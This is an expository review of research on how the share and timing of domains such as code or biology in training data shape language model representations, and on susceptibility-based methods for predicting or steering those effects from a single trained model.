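To explain the results, Feng and colleagues analyze a two-layer linear network, which computes W₁W₂x from an input x. If its weights start close to zero, the network learns features one at a time, in decreasing order of singular value. A feature's singular value measures how strongly an input direction and its output vary together across the training data. If a feature occurs in only one domain, its effective singular value is αβ, where α is the domain's share of the data and β is the feature's strength within that domain. If the share is zero, so is the singular value, and the network never learns the feature.

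The example below uses invented numbers. One feature occurs only in biology text, with a strength of 20, and the other occurs in all other text, with a strength of 0.5. Learning time, in arbitrary units, is roughly one divided by the effective singular value.

| | 0% biology | 1% biology | 4% biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular value, biology feature | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Singular value, other feature | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.48 |
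| Learning time, biology feature | Never | 5 | 1.25 |
| Learning time, other feature | 2 | 2.02 | 2.08 |

Raising biology's share from 1% to 4% makes the network learn the biology feature before the other feature. In both cases, the network has seen the same amount of biology text by the time it learns the biology feature, since 5 × 1% = 1.25 × 4%.

This is exactly what the strict delay hypothesis predicts, and it holds generally for a feature like this. Let s be the strength that the network has learned so far. The feature adds α(s − β)² to the loss, and gradient descent from small, equal weights in the two layers gives

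ds/dt = 4αs(β − s)

The share α changes only the speed of learning, so the learned strength s depends on αt, the exposure. For any share above zero, s ends at β. (The paper's formal theorem gives the learned strength as αβ, which would make the endpoint depend on the share, but α(s − β)² is lowest at s = β.) In this model, raising biology's share from 0% to 1% changes the endpoint, but raising it further to 4% changes only the timing. This assumes the network has room for every feature. Elhage and colleagues' network lacked that room and dropped a feature that became too rare.

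Language models also tend to learn common material earlier. For instance, Wang and colleagues found that their model learned Chinese tokens slightly later than English ones, though this may be partly because the tokenizer splits the two languages differently.

The linear network also offers an explanation for forgetting. If a music feature is still at zero after pretraining, post-training cannot develop it, because the gradient for each layer is multiplied by the other layer's weight, which is zero. The network can then reduce its music loss only by changing features that general text also uses, and fine-tuning on chemistry changes them again. With early exposure, the network has a separate music feature, and fine-tuning on chemistry leaves it unchanged because chemistry text never activates it.

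The mechanism is plausible, but the assumptions in the formal proof contradict one another. For a shared feature with strength p in general text and q in domain text, the proof assumes that q − p > c for a constant c, that β < c/2, and that αβ > (1 − α)p + αq. The first two assumptions make q more than twice as large as β, but the third requires β to be larger than q. The proof also sets unlearned features to exactly zero after pretraining. In practice they would only be small, and long enough post-training could still develop them.

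### When code enters the mixture

Many developers add specialist text in a late phase of pretraining called midtraining, keeping some general text in the mixture. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, trained Pythia models on 128 billion tokens and varied when code entered the mixture and at what share. The best share depended on the timing, which describes the results better than the paper's statement that timing often matters more than the share. When code entered at about 12 billion tokens, a share of 80% gave the lowest loss on code, but when it entered at 105 billion, 80% did much worse than 10%.

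A model that starts on code early also trains on more of it, so the amount of code may explain part of the early start's advantage, but it can't explain the late result. If both late runs continued to 128 billion tokens, the model with 80% code trained on about 18 billion tokens of code, and the model with 10% trained on only 2.3 billion.

A comparison with unmixed code supports the same conclusion. The table gives loss on Python code after fine-tuning, averaged over five fine-tuning seeds. The amounts of code are calculated from the schedule.

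| Code added to pretraining | Code tokens | Loss, 70 million parameters | Loss, 160 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.656 | 2.314 |
| 20% from 12.6 billion tokens on | 23 billion | 2.504 | 2.134 |
| 100% from 83 billion tokens on | 45 billion | 2.530 | 2.219 |

Half as much code helped more when it was spread over a longer period and mixed with web text. Liu and colleagues suggest that models become less able to adapt as training goes on. Another possible reason is that the learning rate followed a cosine schedule and was already low when the late code was added. This would make late code less effective, but it doesn't obviously explain why a larger amount did worse than a smaller one. The timing experiments covered only models with 70 million and 160 million parameters.

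The researchers also compared activations, using CKA on programming problems. Fine-tuning changed the final layer less in models that had trained on code during midtraining. After fine-tuning, models with and without midtraining were highly similar. The losses in the table still differ clearly at that point, so this similarity doesn't establish that the models reached a common endpoint. The remaining difference is either in directions to which CKA is insensitive or in the readout. The comparison also lacks a baseline from different pretraining seeds, and it tests the effect of having midtraining at all rather than the effect of seeing code early or late.

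Text seen late in training can still change a model's representations considerably. *PRISM* (2026) compared models before and after midtraining. In one model, the CKA similarity between the two versions' final layers was about 0.63 on math problems and 0.89 on general text, so the change was much larger for math.

### Which domain comes first

In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained models with 100 million to a billion parameters on code, mathematics, German or Finnish for the first half of training and mostly on English for the second, reversing the usual order. At every size, these models finished with a higher English loss than models that had started with English. But the English-first models had trained on roughly twice as much English, which could also explain the difference. Harwani and Zheng consider the second half long enough for the loss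 to converge, which would make that explanation less likely but still possible.

Harwani and Zheng's experiments with small image classifiers are somewhat clearer. Networks that first learned random labels remained worse at the real task, even after training on it until accuracy leveled off. The gap was large in narrow networks and nearly disappeared in wide ones. Harwani and Zheng also recorded which hidden units were most active for each task. Narrow networks generally reused more units from the first task, although the pattern was less regular for the top 1% of units. The order of training may therefore have a more lasting effect on networks with little spare capacity.

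*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) kept the amount of text fixed and inserted a phase of abstract, nonlinguistic data at one of five points in the training of a 135-million-parameter model. The phase helped later language learning most when it came at the very beginning. Adding three further phases had mixed effects. The study provides little evidence about how the model represented the abstract data itself.

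One study of timing did examine activations. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They began adding harmful web pages rewritten to explain the risks, along with examples of refusals, either at the start or after 20% or 60% of training. Linear probes on the final layer separated safe from harmful text more cleanly when these additions began earlier.

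Exposure differs here too, since starting the additions at 0% of training leaves 2.5 times as much training with them as starting at 60%. The effect was also strongest when the researchers inserted a special marker into harmful text. A model prepares its next prediction in its final layer, so learning to predict the marker would by itself make harmful text easier to separate from other text there.

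### A trace of training order

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) give more direct evidence in *Fresh in Memory* that training order affects activations. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on facts about 16,000 famous people, replacing each name with a random string so that the model could not use what it had learned about them in pretraining. They divided the people into six groups and trained on one group at a time, with five passes over each.

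Afterward, they gave the model questions about the people and averaged its activations for each group. When projected onto a plane, the six averages lay almost on a straight line, in the order the model had trained on the groups. A linear probe could tell people in the first group from people in the last with over 90% accuracy when tested on people left out of its training.

They then trained the model for 30 more passes on all six groups mixed together. The model had now seen each group equally often, and nothing in the mixed data distinguished the groups. Probe accuracy fell to about 63%, still well above the 50% expected by chance. With more natural aliases, such as "prickly cyan mouse", it fell from about 80% to 60%. Most of the drop came in the first few passes, and accuracy then stayed roughly flat. Probes scored 50% in three controls: a model trained only on the mixed data, a model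 with no fine-tuning, and probes trained on shuffled labels.

The direction mainly reflects how recently the model trained on a group. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained on an earlier group again, its average moved to the recent end of the line. Extra passes over a group also moved its average toward the recent end, so the position depends partly on the amount of training. They found that differences in loss, activation size and confidence did not fully explain the effect.

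This is evidence against the strict delay hypothesis, because equal exposure did not make the activations identical. But the experiment concerns fine-tuning, and a model that already has a developed representation of people may react differently from one still forming it. The remaining trace is also weak, since at 63% accuracy the groups overlap heavily, and the model may answer questions about them equally well. A similar trace of when biology appeared in pretraining would count as a difference in representation, but perhaps not an important one.

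### Reordering a whole corpus

Reordering the pretraining data does not seem to change the broad course of a model's development. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models on the same 300 billion tokens in different orders. One order was random, and the others sorted passages by word frequency, by the age at which people typically learn the words, or by the variety of verbs. Every order gave each domain the same total share but distributed it differently over training. Sorting by word frequency, for example, put more code near the beginning, more biomedical abstracts near the middle and more web text near the end.

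To identify phases of training, they calculated 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their overall size. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigns each checkpoint to one of a few states. With five states, the models trained on different data orders all went through the same phases but spent different amounts of time in them. This fits the finding that different models learn skills in a similar order.

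These statistics are too coarse to show how a model represents biomedical text. Some specific abilities depended on the order of the training text. Sorting by verb variety improved accuracy on one type of question construction by about nine points on average. Sorting by word frequency reduced accuracy on superlative quantifiers, such as "at most", by about 14 points. The gain on questions disappeared in the 410-million-parameter model, and differences in training stability were also small by that size.

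Elgaar and Amiri trained three seeds of their two smallest models, so those runs would suit a more direct test. A researcher could compute CKA on biomedical abstracts between models trained in different orders and compare it with CKA between seeds. Total share would be equal, so only the order of the corpus would differ systematically.

An experiment with BERT-type models suggests that domain text can still improve a representation after general pretraining. In *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations*, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni (2025) compared models trained only on a domain, only on general text, or on general text and then a domain. The seven domains, which included movie reviews, toxic comments and medical abstracts, had between 56,000 and 100 million words each, while the general text had 3.3 billion. They trained simple probes on the models' activations using only 100 to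 1,000 labeled examples, measured how well the probes classified texts, and averaged the results over five seeds.

When the pretraining domain matched the task, training on domain text alone usually did about as well as training on general text alone, except with the smallest corpus. Training on general text and then domain text gave the largest improvements. When the domain did not match the task, the added text sometimes made the probes less accurate, and the gains were larger for domains whose wording resembled the task's.

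The experiment has no model trained on a mix of both corpora, so it cannot show whether the domain text would have helped more if it had come earlier in training.

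## Predicting the effect of a small change in share from one run

*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a single trained model to estimate the effect of a small shift in the data, such as a slightly larger share of biology. Researchers would normally train a second model to measure this effect. The idea comes from physics, where a material's magnetic susceptibility is the amount its magnetization changes in a weak magnetic field. For a neural network, the shift in the data plays the role of the field, and the susceptibility of a component, such as an attention head, measures how strongly that component responds to the shift.

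### How to estimate a susceptibility

The procedure has six steps:

1. **Mix in a little of the probe distribution.** If q is the original training distribution and q′ is a probe distribution, such as pure biology text, the shifted distribution is q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′. If biology makes up 1% of q, an h of about 0.03 raises it to 4%, and all the original text shrinks in proportion.
2. **Choose an observable.** This is any number that depends on the model's weights w. For an attention head, Baker and colleagues use φ(w) = L(w) − L(w*), where L is the loss on the original mixture, w* are the trained weights, and only the head's own weights may differ from w*.
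3. **Average the observable over nearby weights.** Each setting of the weights gets a probability proportional to exp(−nβL_h(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²), where L_h is the loss on q_h. This favors weights that have a low loss and lie close to w*. Baker and colleagues set nβ to 30 and γ to 300.
4. **Take the derivative of this average with respect to h.** The susceptibility is χ = (1/nβ) ∂⟨φ⟩_h/∂h at h = 0.
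5. **Rewrite the derivative as a covariance.** It equals χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL), where ΔL is the loss on the probe text minus the loss on the original mixture.
6. **Estimate the covariance by sampling.** Starting from w*, the researchers take gradient steps with added random noise, a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. They record φ and ΔL along the way, using four chains of 200 draws each.

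Step 5 makes a second training run unnecessary. A small increase in h multiplies the probability of each setting of the weights by exp(−nβhΔL), up to a constant factor. Settings with an above-average ΔL become less likely, and if they also tend to have an above-average φ, the average φ falls. The covariance between ΔL and φ measures this tendency and can be computed at the original mixture.

The table below shows four samples with invented numbers, taking biology as the probe.

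| Sample | Rise in overall loss, φ | Biology loss minus overall loss, ΔL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.34 |

The averages are 0.03 and 0.25. Multiplying each sample's two deviations from these averages gives 0.0010, 0.0003, 0 and 0.0027. The covariance is the mean of these products, 0.001, so the susceptibility is −0.001. Raising biology from 1% to 4% should then change the average φ by nβ × χ × h = 30 × −0.001 × 0.03 ≈ −0.0009, from 0.0300 to 0.0291.

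The susceptibility is negative because the changes to the head that raise overall loss the most raise the loss on biology text even more. This suggests that the head helps the model predict biology text. Baker and colleagues call a negative value expression and a positive one suppression, and they apply these terms mainly to single tokens, relative to the average token. The terms are only loose descriptions, because in a preliminary check the researchers found no simple relation between a head's susceptibility to a token and its direct effect on that token's score.

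The published estimates also differ slightly from the formula. Baker and colleagues vary only the head's weights to calculate ⟨φΔL⟩ and ⟨φ⟩, but all the model's weights to calculate ⟨ΔL⟩, so the result is not exactly a covariance over one set of samples. They also use a mixture with 10% probe text instead of pure probe text, which makes the estimates about a tenth as large.

### Responses to different sources

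Baker and colleagues applied the method to a transformer with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each. The model had trained on part of the Pile, a public corpus built from sources such as GitHub, PubMed and Wikipedia. They estimated each head's response to 13 of these sources, among others.

The heads responded differently to some sources. When the data shifted toward code, one head in the first layer had a susceptibility between −0.05 and −0.06, while its neighbor's was between 0.01 and 0.02. The first head did not stand out on court opinions or technology discussions. Code contains a lot of spaces, and this head's stronger response to the space character explained about a third of the gap between the two heads' negative responses to code. A head's response to a source can therefore be partly a response to the source's formatting.

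The same problem could affect biology. In biomedical papers, the tokens with the strongest negative susceptibilities included fragments of "proinsulin" and "kinase". The model's vocabulary had only 5,000 tokens, so such words were split into pieces, and a strong response might reflect spelling more than biological knowledge. Response sizes are also hard to compare across sources, because a probe that differs more from the original mixture generally produces a larger response. Responses to ordinary web text were small, probably because web text already makes up about 18% of the Pile.

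A response matrix holds the estimates, with a row for each source or token and a column for each head. Baker and colleagues built one from 20,000 tokens per source and used principal component analysis to find its main patterns. The largest pattern was nearly the same for every head and explained 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. It mostly separated word endings from spaces and the beginnings of words. Part of the similarity across heads may come from the estimator, since ⟨ΔL⟩ is the same for every head.

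The next pattern explained only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, but it was more informative. It separated the heads of the induction circuit from the other heads. Earlier research had identified this circuit, which continues sequences that appeared earlier in the text, by other means. The pattern appeared in all four seeds, which is good evidence that response matrices can reveal real structure in a small model.

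Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, used the same approach on Pythia-14M. They calculated how every attention head responded to each of 780,000 tokens in context and grouped tokens with similar responses into 510 clusters. Asterisks used for multiplication fell into different clusters from those used for italics, while different letters used as variables after a multiplication sign shared a cluster. The responses therefore depend on a token's role as well as its identity.

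Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) matched a feature that a sparse autoencoder had found in the larger Pythia-70M. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into this rate, because several features can be active on a token that belongs to only one cluster. When they recalculated the responses in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, tokens from the same cluster still tended to lie close together. However, most of the examples they describe concern grammar, notation or formatting, not topics. The clusters show what a model responds to, but not whether retraining on a different mixture would have the predicted effect.

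### A prediction tested by retraining

Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*. They trained a 15-million-parameter transformer to generate 16-by-16 grids of filled and empty squares in which a connected path of filled squares runs from bottom to top. The training data mixed sparse and dense grids. They isolated the part of the susceptibility that came from squares that had to be filled to complete a path, and concluded from it that sparser grids should make paths easier to learn.

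The researchers then retrained the model on mixtures weighted toward sparse or dense grids. As predicted, it learned to generate paths sooner with more sparse grids and later with more dense ones. The full susceptibility would not have given this prediction, because it mainly reflected how well the model was calibrated across the mixture. The method can evidently predict the direction of an effect, but only if researchers isolate the right part of the response.

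### Choosing data to produce a change

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, run the calculation in reverse. They start with a desired change in the observables and work out which change in the data should produce it. If χ is the response matrix, now with a row for each observable and a column for each source or token, a small change dh in the data changes the averages by

dμ = χ dh

where constant factors are left out. The change in the data that should produce a target dμ is

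dh = χ⁺ dμ

Here χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of χ. It gives the smallest change in the data that reaches the target, or that comes as close as possible if none does.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two heads respond to code and biology as follows.

| | Code | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | −4 | −1 |
| Head B | −2 | −3 |

To lower A's average by 1 without affecting B, the researcher should raise code by 0.3 and lower biology by 0.2. A then changes by −4 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.2 = −1, and B by −2 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.2 = 0. Raising code alone would also have lowered B.

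**Induction circuit.** Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction circuit in the same 3-million-parameter architecture. They identified the tokens most strongly associated with the circuit, mainly repeats of earlier sequences, and multiplied their contribution to the training loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4. They trained four models for each multiplier. The tokens stayed in the input, as in Rathi and Radford's loss masking.

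With weights of 2 and 4, the circuit formed earlier and became stronger. Models with a weight of 4 often had three induction heads, while the ordinary models had one or sometimes two. With a weight of 0, induction heads hardly formed at all. Extra weight therefore mainly affected timing, though it also changed how many heads took part. Training lasted only about 20,000 steps, so the models with a weight of 0 could in principle have developed the circuit later.

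This is fairly weak evidence for the method, since one could have guessed without a response matrix that training more on repeated sequences would help a model learn to continue them.

**Parentheses.** Another experiment changed which structure formed. Wang and Murfet trained small transformers to decide whether strings of parentheses were correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are not nested. A model could therefore classify every training example correctly by checking the nesting or by counting each kind of parenthesis. Testing the model on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned.

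To influence the choice, they used the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights around a solution. Consider all the nearby weights with a loss within ε of the solution's. For very small ε, λ is the number of times the volume of this region halves when ε is halved. If solutions A and B have equal loss, Bayesian theory favors the one with the lower λ, with odds of roughly

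n^(λ_B − λ_A) to 1 in favor of A

where n is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples and a difference of 0.5, the odds are 100 to 1. Wang and Murfet looked for training strings that would raise λ more for one rule than for the other, then generated more strings of that kind. Ordinary training does not sample from a Bayesian posterior, so the theory does not guarantee that the preferred rule will win.

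Each dataset was used to train 100 models. The accuracy below is measured on the omitted strings, where a pure counting rule scores 0 and a pure nesting rule scores 1.

| Strings added to the training data | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.310 |
| Nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end | 0.004 |
| Nearly equal counts, with closing parentheses tending to come early | 0.497 |

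Adding the nearly nested strings made all 100 models learn to count. Both rules give the same answer on every added string, so the new data did not rule out nesting. This is some of the best evidence that a change in the mixture can determine which solution a model learns, as the different-endpoint hypothesis requires. But the task was unusual in having two perfect solutions. Models trained on the original data already differed in which one they learned, and the new mixture changed how often models learned each one.

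The other dataset had the intended effect, but not through the mechanism Wang and Murfet predicted. They expected the added strings to raise λ for the counting rule, but λ fell for both rules, and much more for nesting. They suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a linear approximation.

**Spaces and brackets.** In two further experiments, Wang and Murfet changed the training text by hand, without using the response matrix to choose the change. In a two-dimensional map of the original model's responses, tokens that follow long runs of spaces formed a distinct protrusion. This protrusion largely broke up when the researchers removed the long runs from the training text. When they instead added long runs of closing curly brackets, a similar protrusion appeared for brackets. The bracket result is harder to interpret because they mapped the new model's responses on the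 altered text and the original model's on ordinary text, so some of the difference may come from the texts themselves.

In a larger application, *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reweighted the training data of a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores chatbot answers. This raised the model's accuracy by 14.2 percentage points on comparisons where length and formatting favor the worse answer.

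### Where linear prediction fails

Quadrupling biology's share from 1% to 4% is still a small change to the whole mixture. In the four-sample example, the linear prediction and exact reweighting both give 0.0291 for this change. For a switch to pure biology, the linear prediction is 0, while exact reweighting gives about 0.017. Exact reweighting may also be inaccurate for that switch, because it relies on samples near the original weights, and training on pure biology could lead far from those weights.

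That could happen after a small change too, if it crosses a threshold like the critical share for memorizing biographies. Suppose a model trained on 1% biology has not learned some rare fact, and the best model at 4% has learned it. The sampler draws only weights close to those of the 1% model, so it may never reach weights that store the fact. Its estimate would then describe how the existing solution adjusts and miss the new one.

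A large response is sometimes a sign of a coming transition. In *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026), a measure of susceptibility peaked where the distribution of weights fluctuated between competing solutions. The researchers varied how strongly the distribution favored low loss, not the share of a topic. A sampler confined to one solution would probably miss such a peak. Hitchcock and colleagues saw nothing unusual near the density at which connected paths suddenly become common in large grids, but their grids were small and they had not designed the experiment to look for an effect there.

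A response can also change as training continues. In *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), the original model's responses to repeated sequences stayed small until about step 2,000, then grew as the induction circuit formed. In another experiment by Hitchcock and colleagues, a transformer learned to simulate colliding particles. Early in training, the susceptibility of its attention heads implied that more collisions in the data would raise the average loss. Once the model had learned to handle collisions, the susceptibility changed sign. An estimate from an early checkpoint may therefore get even the direction of a later effect wrong.

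Susceptibilities are not well suited to distinguishing whether a smaller share of a topic delays a representation or changes the one the model ends up with. They estimate how an average over nearby weights would shift, and training time is not a variable in that average. A researcher could estimate them at many checkpoints, but would still have to retrain the model with a small share of biology to learn whether it eventually reaches the same representation.

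Another limitation is that Baker and colleagues' φ measures how much the loss rises when a head's weights vary, not how the model represents biology. Two models could have the same average φ but place "mitochondrion" at different distances from "chloroplast". The definition allows other observables, such as the cosine similarity between the activations for these two words, averaged over many sentences. A researcher could estimate how this similarity would respond to more biology text and test the prediction directly by training models at 1% and 4%, but none of these studies has done so.

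Most of the evidence also comes from very small models. Cost is one reason, though perhaps not the main one. Baker and colleagues estimated responses for every attention head in one checkpoint of Pythia-410M for about $2,000, and did the same for Pythia-1.4B for about $5,000. The accuracy of the sampling is less certain. Baker and colleagues say that the effect of the sampling settings on the estimates is poorly understood, and Hitchcock and colleagues did not systematically test whether their results depended on those settings.

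### Whether responses are reproducible

Even an accurate estimate for one model might not apply to another. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, points out that research on susceptibilities does not measure whether a response repeats when training actually continues. Truong tested this with a different kind of perturbation, in one-layer transformers learning modular addition. At selected checkpoints, Truong tripled the weight decay (a setting that shrinks the weights) for 200 steps and compared the result with an undisturbed copy trained on the same batches. Truong repeated this three times per checkpoint with different batches.

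The responses had a reliability of 0.934 out of 1 after 500 steps and were less reproducible over longer periods. Truong took 15 measurements of each checkpoint's weights, representations and optimizer. Within a run, these measurements helped predict how a checkpoint would respond, even after allowing for its loss and the size of its weights.

The measurements were much less useful between runs. Truong used them to pair each checkpoint with one from another run that should respond to further training in the same way. Adding the measurements appeared to improve the matches by 16.1%, but 30% of placebo tests, which shuffled the measurements between runs, did at least as well. Two checkpoints with similar internal measurements can still respond differently to further training.

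The study covers one small task and does not change the data, so it does not show that responses to biology text would vary in the same way. To test this, a researcher could take checkpoints from several seeds, continue training each one several times with slightly more biology text and several times without the increase, and compare the measured changes with those predicted from susceptibilities.
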